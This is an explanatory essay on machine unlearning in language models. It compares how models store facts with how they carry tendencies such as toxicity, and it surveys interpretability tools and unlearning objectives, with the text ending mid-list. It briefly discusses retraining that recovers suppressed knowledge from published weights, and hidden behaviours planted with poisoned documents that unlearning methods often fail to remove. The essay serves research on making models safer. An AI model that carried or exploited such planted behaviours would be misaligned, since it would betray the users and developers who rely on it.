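# Factual recall and generative tendencies in language models: how they differ inside the model and what that means for unlearning

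## Background: how a transformer works, how researchers look inside it, and what unlearning is

Machine unlearning tries to remove something from a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. The target can be a fact or a tendency. Suppose a woman discovers that a chatbot gives strangers her address, and she asks the company behind it to remove it from the model. Another user complains that the same chatbot insults people. The address is part of a factual association, a link the model has learned between a subject (her name), a relation (lives at) and an answer (the address). Insulting people is a tendency. The insults can appear in a conversation about anything, in wordings that occur nowhere in the training data, so there is no single answer to delete.

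Do facts and tendencies depend on different mechanisms inside the model? If so, does removing them require different methods?

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, answer yes to both questions, using dangerous knowledge and toxic language as their two cases. The argument is attractive, but the two mechanisms might differ less than they appear to, or differ in a way that doesn't matter for editing the weights. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of the parts of a model, the tools researchers use to inspect them, and the training objectives called unlearning.

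### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It starts by turning each token in the text into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of GPT2-medium, a small model in which $d$ is 1,024, to study toxicity.

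That vector is the beginning of the residual stream, and there is one such stream at each token position. The model then has a stack of layers, 24 in GPT2-medium, and each layer adds something to the stream in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as layer $\ell$ receives it, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step, and $h_\ell$ is what goes on to the next layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).) Both steps only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream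 as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the contributions add up, researchers can split the final result into parts and measure how much each layer added towards an answer such as "Paris".

After the last layer, the model scores each token $w$ by taking the dot product $e_w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the stream and $e_w$ is the token's row in an output matrix. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

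Attention is the step that moves information between positions. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model has to produce "Rome" at the position of "in", but the landmark's name is at least two tokens earlier. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the current position, each head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws on is separable from what it copies from them.

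The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) has no access to other positions. It transforms the stream at one position and adds the result back. An example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is the Golden Gate Bridge: once attention has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one stream, it falls to an MLP layer to combine the two into the bridge itself. The calculation is a sum:

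$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector $x$ is the residual stream at one position, as the MLP layer receives it. The index $i$ runs over the layer's neurons, of which GPT2-medium has 4,096 per layer. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, both lists of $d$ learned weights, the same length as $x$. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points the same way as the key. In the original transformer, the activation function $\sigma$ was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, a single number that multiplies $v_i$. With ReLU, a neuron whose dot product is 3 adds three times its value vector to the stream, and a neuron whose dot product is −2 adds nothing.

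Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this sum its usual interpretation. In their account, each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and the matching value vector raises the probability of tokens likely to follow that pattern. Unlike a table lookup, which returns one entry, an MLP layer adds up the value vectors of all the active neurons, whose activations need not sum to one. The paper also points out that two thirds of a standard layer's weights are in the MLP, since its key and value matrices hold $8d^2$ weights and the attention matrices hold $4d^2$. Later research on where models store facts concentrates on the MLP layers.

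A fuller version of the sum, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), has two bias terms, one that shifts the point at which each neuron fires and one that the layer adds whatever the input. Newer models such as Llama 3 use gated MLP layers, where $m_i$ is the product of two terms, each with its own set of input weights. The output is still a weighted sum of value vectors. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too, which are different objects; from here on the words refer to the MLP.)

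In all these versions $v_i$ is a fixed weight and $m_i$ depends on the text. A neuron whose value vector promotes insults contributes nothing while its activation is zero. You could therefore stop its contribution either by rewriting $v_i$ or by keeping $v_i$ and changing the stream that reaches the key.

### How researchers look inside

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers frequently look for directions instead. A direction is a vector in the space of activations. The further the stream extends along it, the more the text has some property, such as being toxic, formal or French. Some properties may not correspond to a single direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that all concepts are best represented as directions from the weaker one that some are, and they list counterexamples to the strong version.

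The most common way to find a direction is to train a probe. You collect activations from texts that people have labelled, as toxic or non-toxic for instance, and fit a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe bases its prediction on $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, and its weight vector $w$ can serve as a candidate direction.

If the probe predicts well on new texts, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. The information might be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers, or the probe might detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as swear words in the prompt. A powerful enough probe can even succeed by exploiting noise, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and compare the accuracy. A probe can also fail because the information is there in a form too complicated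 for it to detect. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that unlearning has removed the knowledge, although people sometimes cite one as evidence that it has.

One remedy is to remove the direction and see what happens. In amnesic probing the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

which leaves the activations with no component along $w$, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, that is evidence that the model was using the information, provided the operation has not damaged something else on the way. If it doesn't, the model may still hold a second copy elsewhere.

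Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, changes a model's internal activations and measures the effect on its output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activations at one place, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with the saved ones. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that place carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the model carries that information. The best-known early version used one prompt, corrupted it with random noise, and then restored clean activations piece by piece. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer two prompts because the researcher then controls exactly what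 differs between the runs.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. A component can easily pass one test and fail the other. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing. If both are needed, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. Some models also have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and corruption method can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

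Two further limits matter when comparing facts with tendencies. First, a successful patch shows where in a run a signal takes effect, which may not be where the responsible weights are, because activations copied from layer 15 already carry whatever layers 1 to 14 computed. Second, a fact usually comes down to one or a few tokens, so the score of "Rome" is a good measure, but tendencies are harder to measure this way. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), readouts of this kind suit narrow prediction tasks but are often too narrow for generative behaviour such as following instructions. An insult, for example, can take many forms and build up over a whole paragraph. Tracing therefore works better for facts than for tendencies, and some of the apparent difference between the two could come from researchers having studied them with different tools.

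A third technique needs no labelled data and, in its simplest form, no input text either. Because value vectors go into the same stream that the model finally compares with the output matrix, you can compare a value vector with that matrix directly. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream changes the probability of token $w$ as follows, if nothing further happens to the stream before the output:

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\, \exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

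An active neuron raises the logit of token $w$ if $e_w \cdot v_i$ is positive and lowers it if the product is negative. The tokens with the highest values of $e_w \cdot v_i$ are the ones the neuron promotes most, which might be place names or obscenities. The logit lens ranks the vocabulary in the same way, but uses the residual stream at an intermediate layer in place of $v_i$.

Reading a vector this way assumes that nothing further happens to it. But a vector added in layer 3 of 24 passes through twenty-one more layers, and the early layers may use a different internal format from the output matrix. Geva and colleagues called their own assumption of a shared format naive, and saw little correspondence between keys and values in the lower layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a separate translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens does so by using the average effect that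 a small change at one layer has on the last. Even with these corrections, the result is a list of single tokens, and neither the logit lens nor the tuned lens shows that the model uses what the list contains.

In steering, the researcher intervenes while the model runs by adding a multiple of a direction $w$ to the residual stream $x$ or subtracting it, as in $x \leftarrow x - s\,w$, where $s$ sets the strength. If subtracting a supposed toxicity direction makes the output less toxic without ruining its grammar, that is causal evidence that the direction matters, which a probe alone cannot provide. It doesn't show that the direction is the model's full representation of toxicity. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a model declines certain requests: a direction that increases or decreases refusal need not be the only representation of it or a complete one. Steering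 also leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns when the subtraction stops.

### What unlearning is

The strict definition of unlearning divides the full training data $D$ into a forget set $F$, whose effect is to be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. A model has unlearned $F$ if nobody could tell it apart from a model trained from the start on the retain set alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should keep the word "unlearning" for this and use other terms, such as suppression or editing, for the rest. They have a point, especially about tendencies, because "Stop insulting people" states a policy that requires somebody to decide what counts as an insult, and it does not identify a set of training documents.

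Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, though, so most researchers use the word more loosely, for any fine-tuning meant to remove one thing and spare the others. The usual recipe minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material or changes its response to it. The retain loss rises as the model drifts on everything else, and $\alpha$ sets how much that drift counts. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the model forgets little. In practice, the two sets only stand in for the data the model originally learned from. To remove dangerous biology knowledge, researchers have used PubMed papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. For toxicity, Atil and colleagues use a collection of toxic sentences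 as the forget set and also use Wikipedia text as the retain set.

**Gradient ascent** is the crudest forget loss. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make text in the forget set $F$ less probable. The loss to minimize is $L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}[\log p_\theta(x)]$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $x$. The logarithm can fall without limit, so this loss has no minimum, and only the retain loss or stopping early prevents it from ruining the model.

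**DPO**, or Direct Preference Optimization, began as a method for training models on human preferences. Its data are prompts $q$, each with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

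Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, and $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected text than it is under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the texts, not on the model's internal activations, and there is no separate retain loss. Training against insults would use pairs of polite and abusive continuations of the same prompt, while training against the leaked address might use "I don't know" as the preferred text.

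**RMU**, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the inside and ignores the output. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Its forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[\sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u \right\|_2^2\right]$$

For each token $t$ of each text $x$ in the forget data $D_F$, the forget loss penalises the squared distance between $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $c\,u$. Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ denotes the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, $u$ is a random vector of length one, fixed before training, and $c$ is a number that sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$. The retain loss has the same form, but it uses texts from the retain data and replaces $c\,u$ with $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$, the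 activations of the frozen original model. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

If training succeeds, the later layers receive almost the same meaningless vector whatever dangerous question the model is asked. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in every next token, which is why such models give wrong or nonsensical answers. Because the target is random, RMU requires no theory of where a fact is stored or which direction represents it. An earlier version of the method used a meaningful direction, the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" followed by a dangerous subject and on "You are an expert at" followed by the same subject.

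### Suppression, erasure and the relearning test

All three methods can stop a model from giving an answer, but none guarantees that the answer has been removed from the model. Suppression is like a pianist keeping a promise never to play a certain waltz again. Nobody hears the waltz, but the pianist still knows it. Erasure would leave the pianist no better able to play it than someone who had never learned it. An audience can't tell which has happened, but a teacher could by having the pianist practise the first page for an hour. If the last page comes back as well, the waltz had only been suppressed.

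Suppression stops a language model from producing an output but leaves what produced it in the weights. In terms of the MLP sum, the value vector is still there, but its activation stays low. Erasure changes the model so that nobody can recover the information or disposition from the weights. In its web announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety contrasts safeguards that only teach a model to suppress or refuse with unlearning, which it says removes the knowledge altogether. *The WMDP Benchmark* itself is more cautious, acknowledging that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it because it alters only three layers.

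A relearning test checks whether unlearning removed material from a model or only suppressed it. A researcher briefly trains the model on a little of that material, or on something harmless, and measures how much returns. The researcher compares the result with a model that never learned the material, because any model learns something from extra training. If the unlearned model recovers the material faster, or recovers facts that the retraining didn't cover, this indicates that the original was still in the weights. A failure to recover is weaker evidence of removal, because the researcher might have trained for too short a time or on the wrong texts.

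How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. Suppression may be enough for a company that offers its chatbot only through its own website, as long as users can't get around it with prompts. But a company that publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will run the retraining.

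## What separates a fact from a tendency

A company has to decide what to remove from a model before it can check that the removal worked. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists typical targets including identities, personal profiles, passages, whole domains, secrets, behaviours, capabilities, bias and outdated facts. An outdated fact is clearly a fact and a behaviour is clearly a tendency, but a passage or a bias is harder to classify.

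### Four tests

Facts can be listed item by item. The woman's address is one item, and the sports that 1,500 athletes play make a long but finite list of 1,500. A tendency such as insulting people has no complete list, because the model can always compose new insults.

Unlike a tendency, a fact is tied to a particular subject. A woman's address becomes a likely continuation only after the prompt brings her up, by name or by description, whereas an insult can follow a question about football or tax returns.

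A factual question has a correct answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, so researchers can score a model's recall by accuracy. No single continuation of a prompt is correct when they measure a tendency such as toxicity, so they measure how toxic the continuations get and how often. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used 25 continuations per prompt and reported the toxicity of the worst one, averaged across prompts, along with the probability that at least one was toxic.

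In how many unrelated contexts does the model use the target? Almost no text requires the woman's address, whereas a habit of writing formally affects nearly everything a model writes. You can answer the other three questions by thinking about the target, but this one depends on how the model works, because a target that looks narrow might share mechanisms with much else that the model does.

### Hard cases

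| Target | Can you list it? | Does it belong to a subject? | Is there a correct answer? | Unrelated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Reciting a poem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost none |
| Writing in the poet's manner | No | No | No | Many |
| Knowing that a word is a slur | Yes | Yes | Usually | Some |
| Tending to use the slur | No | No | No | Many |
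| Knowing a dangerous procedure | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Being willing to explain it | No | Partly | No | Many |
| Linking "nurse" with "she" | Yes, by occupation | Yes | No | Many |

An Emily Dickinson poem has a fixed text, so each word of a recital is either right or wrong. Her style, with its dashes and half-rhymes, can be used in new poems on subjects she never wrote about. A model could lose the poem and keep the style, because it also learned the style from her other poems and from her imitators. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the two as different problems. It groups copyrighted sentences with personal data, and artistic style with dangerous capabilities.

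Slurs are a harder case because some uses of a model require the knowledge without the tendency. A model that screens forum posts, for example, has to recognise slurs. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying share of text from the forum 4chan, from none up to 25%. With more 4chan text, the models got better at recognising toxic language but also produced more of it. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity during generation, those trained on a larger share of 4chan text were less toxic, until the trend reversed at high shares.

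Their explanation is that a model with little exposure to toxic text represents toxicity along a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and that more exposure reduces this overlap, making the direction better for steering. If that's right, knowing more about toxicity makes a model's tendency to produce it easier to suppress. But the recognition scores were measured before steering, so the experiment doesn't show whether a steered model still recognises slurs as well as it did.

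With a dangerous procedure, such as making a bomb, knowledge and willingness are easier to tell apart. A model may know the recipe but refuse to explain it, or it may comply without knowing the recipe and produce a useless one. Researchers can measure knowledge with exam questions and willingness by the share of requests the model complies with. But the knowledge is less like an address than it seems, because a procedure is made up of many facts, and ordinary chemists need quite a few of them. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system should block only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too.

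The stereotype that links "nurse" with "she" is the most mixed case. As with facts, you can list such links one by one, and naming the occupation in a prompt triggers its link. But there is often no correct answer. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) gave four models sentences that mentioned two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, with a pronoun that could refer to either. When the pronoun was female, the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time.

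Inside the model, a gender stereotype can look much like a fact. In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with 1,000 sentences such as "The nurse is crying because". They corrupted the input, then measured how much of the gap between the probabilities of "she" and "he" returned when they restored the activations at each location. The largest effects came from the early MLP layers at the last token of the occupation and the late attention layers at the end of the sentence. When the researchers held the MLP layers at their corrupted values, restoring the early activations no longer had an effect. They note that this agrees with earlier findings about how models store and retrieve facts.

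Some of that resemblance may come from the measurement, which compares the model's scores for two pronouns. A one-word measure like this suits facts, but it would not detect a stereotype that shaped a whole job reference.

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) compared stereotyped gender with factual gender. The word "king" determines the pronoun that follows "The king laughed because", but nothing determines it after "The salesperson laughed because". In one layer of Llama 2 13B, factual gender depended on relatively few dimensions, each strongly correlated with it, while the stereotype was spread thinly over many. They then edited the MLP layers to erase the stereotype and spare the facts. The stereotype's influence on the choice between "he" and "she" fell from 0.244 to 0.119, where zero means no influence, but the influence of factual gender also fell, from 0.322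 to 0.206. Without the step that protects factual gender, its influence fell to 0.159. The two therefore overlap enough that editing out the stereotype also weakens factual gender.

### A matter of degree

Neither the hard cases nor the model's weights divide neatly into two groups. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring how many contexts use a given part of a model. It estimates how sharply the model's prediction error would rise if an MLP layer's weights were shifted in a particular direction, averaged over a large sample of text. The average effect is large for directions that many texts use and very small for those that matter to only a few. The researchers removed the directions with small average effects from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and tested the edited model.

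| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering them with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The recitation score is low partly because the researchers chose the layers that best suppressed recitation, so the order of the other tasks is more informative. Arithmetic, which most people would call a skill, suffered more than factual recall. On one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The effect also varied among facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%. The tests didn't include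 toxicity or style, so we can only guess where those tendencies would fall on this scale.

Another distinction is between memorised facts and learned skills. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to reverse-engineer how a model recalls facts. They isolated five MLP layers of Pythia 2.8B that could look up the sports of 1,500 athletes, but could not fully explain how the layers did it. They argue that this failure should have been expected with pure memorisation. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help you work out Donovan Mitchell's, so there is no general pattern for the intermediate steps to represent. A skill does involve general patterns, which a researcher might find and interpret.

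People discussing unlearning online have suggested that facts and skills use different circuits and may therefore unlearn differently. Researchers who understood a skill's circuit could edit it directly, but they couldn't do the same for a mass of unrelated facts. However, skills include facts, since nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax. Many tasks also mix the two. For example, a model can form many English plurals by adding "s" but has to memorise "children". Evidence about skills also applies only partly to tendencies such as insulting people, because being able to do something is different from being disposed to do it.

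### What a forget set can specify

The forget set can include the woman's address in full, but only a sample of the insults the model could produce. If the company trains against 5,000 insulting sentences and the model stops producing only those, users won't notice any improvement, so the removal has to generalise to insults that nobody collected.

Triantafillou and colleagues give the two goals different names. Let $F_{\text{full}}$ contain every example in the training data $D$ of the behaviour that the forget set $F$ illustrates. The goals are then to approximate different models:

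$$\text{untraining: } \text{Train}(D \setminus F), \qquad \text{unlearning: } \text{Train}(D \setminus F_{\text{full}})$$

Untraining is another name for unlearning in the strict sense. When the two terms are distinguished, unlearning means producing a model that might as well never have seen the behaviour. The two goals are the same if the forget set $F$ contains every example of the behaviour.

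Otherwise, untraining and unlearning can require very different changes to the model. Suppose $F$ holds a hundred ordinary insults out of millions in the training data. A model trained without those hundred would be just as insulting, so untraining them should leave the model unchanged, while unlearning would require a large change. Untraining depends on how far the model memorised each example, which researchers define as the probability that it gets the example right after training on it, minus the probability if training had left that example out. This difference is near zero for an ordinary insult but would be high for a stranger's address that appeared on only one page.

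Confusing the goals leads people to choose bad methods and tests. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which unlearning methods worked when given a complete list of the corrupted examples but failed catastrophically when given a partial one. They also warn against checking that a dangerous behaviour is gone with membership inference, which tries to detect whether a given text was in the training data. A model could pass this test for every text in the forget set and still have the behaviour because it learned it from other texts.

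The distinction between facts and tendencies doesn't always match the one between untraining and unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues count dangerous knowledge as a case for unlearning, because the forget set contains only some of the relevant texts. Removing even a single fact requires some generalisation. The Eiffel Tower's location appears in thousands of documents, and gradient ascent on one sentence can leave the model able to give the same information in other words. Yoon and colleagues also ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Removing a fact therefore has to cover paraphrases and perhaps some implications, while removing a tendency has to cover texts that may share nothing with the forget set except a trait such as being insulting.

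Some targets may not have a meaningful $F_{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities such as detecting edges in images, which may come from so many different examples that no natural subset accounts for them. The same could well be true of a habit of writing formally.

A forget set can have effects that nobody can fully list, even when its documents are listed exactly. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capabilities" for abilities or habits that a model plausibly owes to the forget set and that extend beyond the examples in it. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and who later has to remove that data. The developer could make the model refuse the original problems, but it would still be better at mathematics in general. By the strict definition, that improvement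 has to go too, to the extent that a model retrained without the data would lack it. Stylistic habits can arise in the same way, and so can hidden behaviours that an attacker plants with a few poisoned documents. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples and existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

Yoon and colleagues object to calling everything "unlearning", in large part because researchers may promise the strict goal and then report only that the model no longer reproduces certain answers. A model that refuses every question scores perfectly on that measure, although a properly retrained model might still give partly correct answers. The terminology is unsettled. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, but would accept it as an umbrella term if authors added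 qualifiers and tied each one to a specific guarantee.

### The argument for different methods

Set out in steps, the argument that Atil and colleagues make is:

1. Factual recall and generative tendencies depend on different mechanisms inside the model.
2. The difference shows where and how to intervene in the weights.
3. Methods that suit one kind of target fail on the other, or disturb it.
4. Unlearning objectives should therefore differ between the two.

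The stereotype experiments cast some doubt on (1), because the same link between "nurse" and "she" resembles a fact in one analysis and a diffuse tendency in another. Even if (1) is true, (2) may not follow, since the place where a signal takes effect need not be the best place to change the weights. Supporting (3) requires trying the same methods on both targets. One possible reason for disturbance is that tendencies use representations the model also needs for much other text, although *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) reports that unlearning one fact can also disrupt superficially similar ones.

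Facts and tendencies might need different unlearning objectives even if the model handled both in exactly the same way, because we can list an address we want removed but can only sample the insults a model might produce.

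## How a language model recalls a fact

To judge whether facts and tendencies depend on different mechanisms, we need an account of each. The standard account of facts comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 on models that were small even then. Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". On this account, recall happens in three steps:

1. At the position of "Music", the last token of the subject, the early and middle MLP layers add attributes of Beats Music to the residual stream. One of them is its connection with Apple.
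2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the final token, "by".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "by" use this information to extract the matching attribute from the stream at "Music", and "Apple" becomes the most probable next token.

The transformer's design partly explains this order. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "Music" is the first position where the model has the whole name. The stream there contains nothing about "is owned by", which comes later in the text. Anything the model looks up at "Music" therefore has to be useful for many possible questions, including ones about the founder or the price as well as the owner.

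### Looking up the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence for the first step using the noise version of causal tracing. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers). Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. When they restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately at that token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

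They also repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. This suggests that the early activations help only because the middle MLP layers then process them. Holding the attention outputs instead did not have this effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs some of the subject's properties. They conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any of these layers, and their method, ROME, rewrites facts by editing just one.

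To see what the MLP layers add, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied the logit lens to the stream at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then took the 50 highest-ranked tokens for each subject, leaving out common words, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share rose from layer to layer and reached nearly 50%. For the average of the name's original token vectors, before any layer had processed them, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

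They then set the MLP outputs at that token to zero in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL. When these were early layers, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers is drastic and may damage more than the lookup, but the equally drastic change to attention did much less harm.

The study of athletes by Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tests more directly whether lookup depends on the question. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one example about golf. In a follow-up post, the team gave Pythia 2.8B just the athlete's name and could still read the sport from the stream with only a small loss of accuracy, so the name alone is enough to trigger the lookup.

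The same post divides the lookup into two stages. The attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname, and the next five MLP layers turn the combined name into a representation that includes the sport. Replacing the outputs of all later attention layers with their averages did little harm to the lookup. The early attention heads are therefore necessary for recall, but here they assemble the name.

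### Extracting the answer

The second and third steps move information between positions, which only attention can do. Geva and colleagues therefore stopped the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The relation therefore seems to reach the final token before the subject's attributes do. Unlike causal tracing, this method shows where information moves between positions.

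To see what information attention moved to the final token, they took each attention layer's contribution there and used the output matrix to convert it into token scores. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In the residual stream at the subject's last token, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so the heads were selecting it from among many other attributes rather than just copying the most prominent word.

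The Google DeepMind team found that, for the athletes, one attention head in layer 16 did most of the extraction. Multiplying its weights by the output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gave a linear classifier that needed no training. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. It started at 100% because they had selected athletes whose sport the model knew. The same small classifier works for about 1,500 athletes, so it can't be where the model stores each athlete's sport.

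We can therefore separate lookup, which adds a subject's attributes to the stream, from extraction, which turns the requested attribute into an answer. The separation isn't complete, though. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links held hundreds each. The method was approximate because it applied the heads to raw token vectors, but the results suggest that models store some facts in attention weights too.

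### Trying to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

Knowing which layers look up a fact doesn't explain how they do it, so the athletes project tried to work out the mechanism for athletes with two-token names. The five MLP layers receive roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and from this they can produce the right sport 86% of the time.

A linear function $f$ of that sum can't do the job, because it would have to satisfy

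$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If the two real players on the left score highly for basketball, at least one of the mixed-up names on the right must too. The layers therefore have to respond to the combination of names, which one neuron can do in principle. Let $a$ be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is positive only for Michael Jordan.

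The simplest hypothesis was that the layers contain many neurons of this kind, each recognising some combinations of names and adding everything the model knows about those people. In a third post, the Google DeepMind team tested it in three ways, and it failed each time:

- If each neuron worked directly from the names, the five layers could operate independently. But blocking the output of one MLP layer from reaching the later ones made the model worse, especially when the output came from the first of the five.
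- The same neurons should matter for everything the model knows about a person. The researchers took nine facts about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
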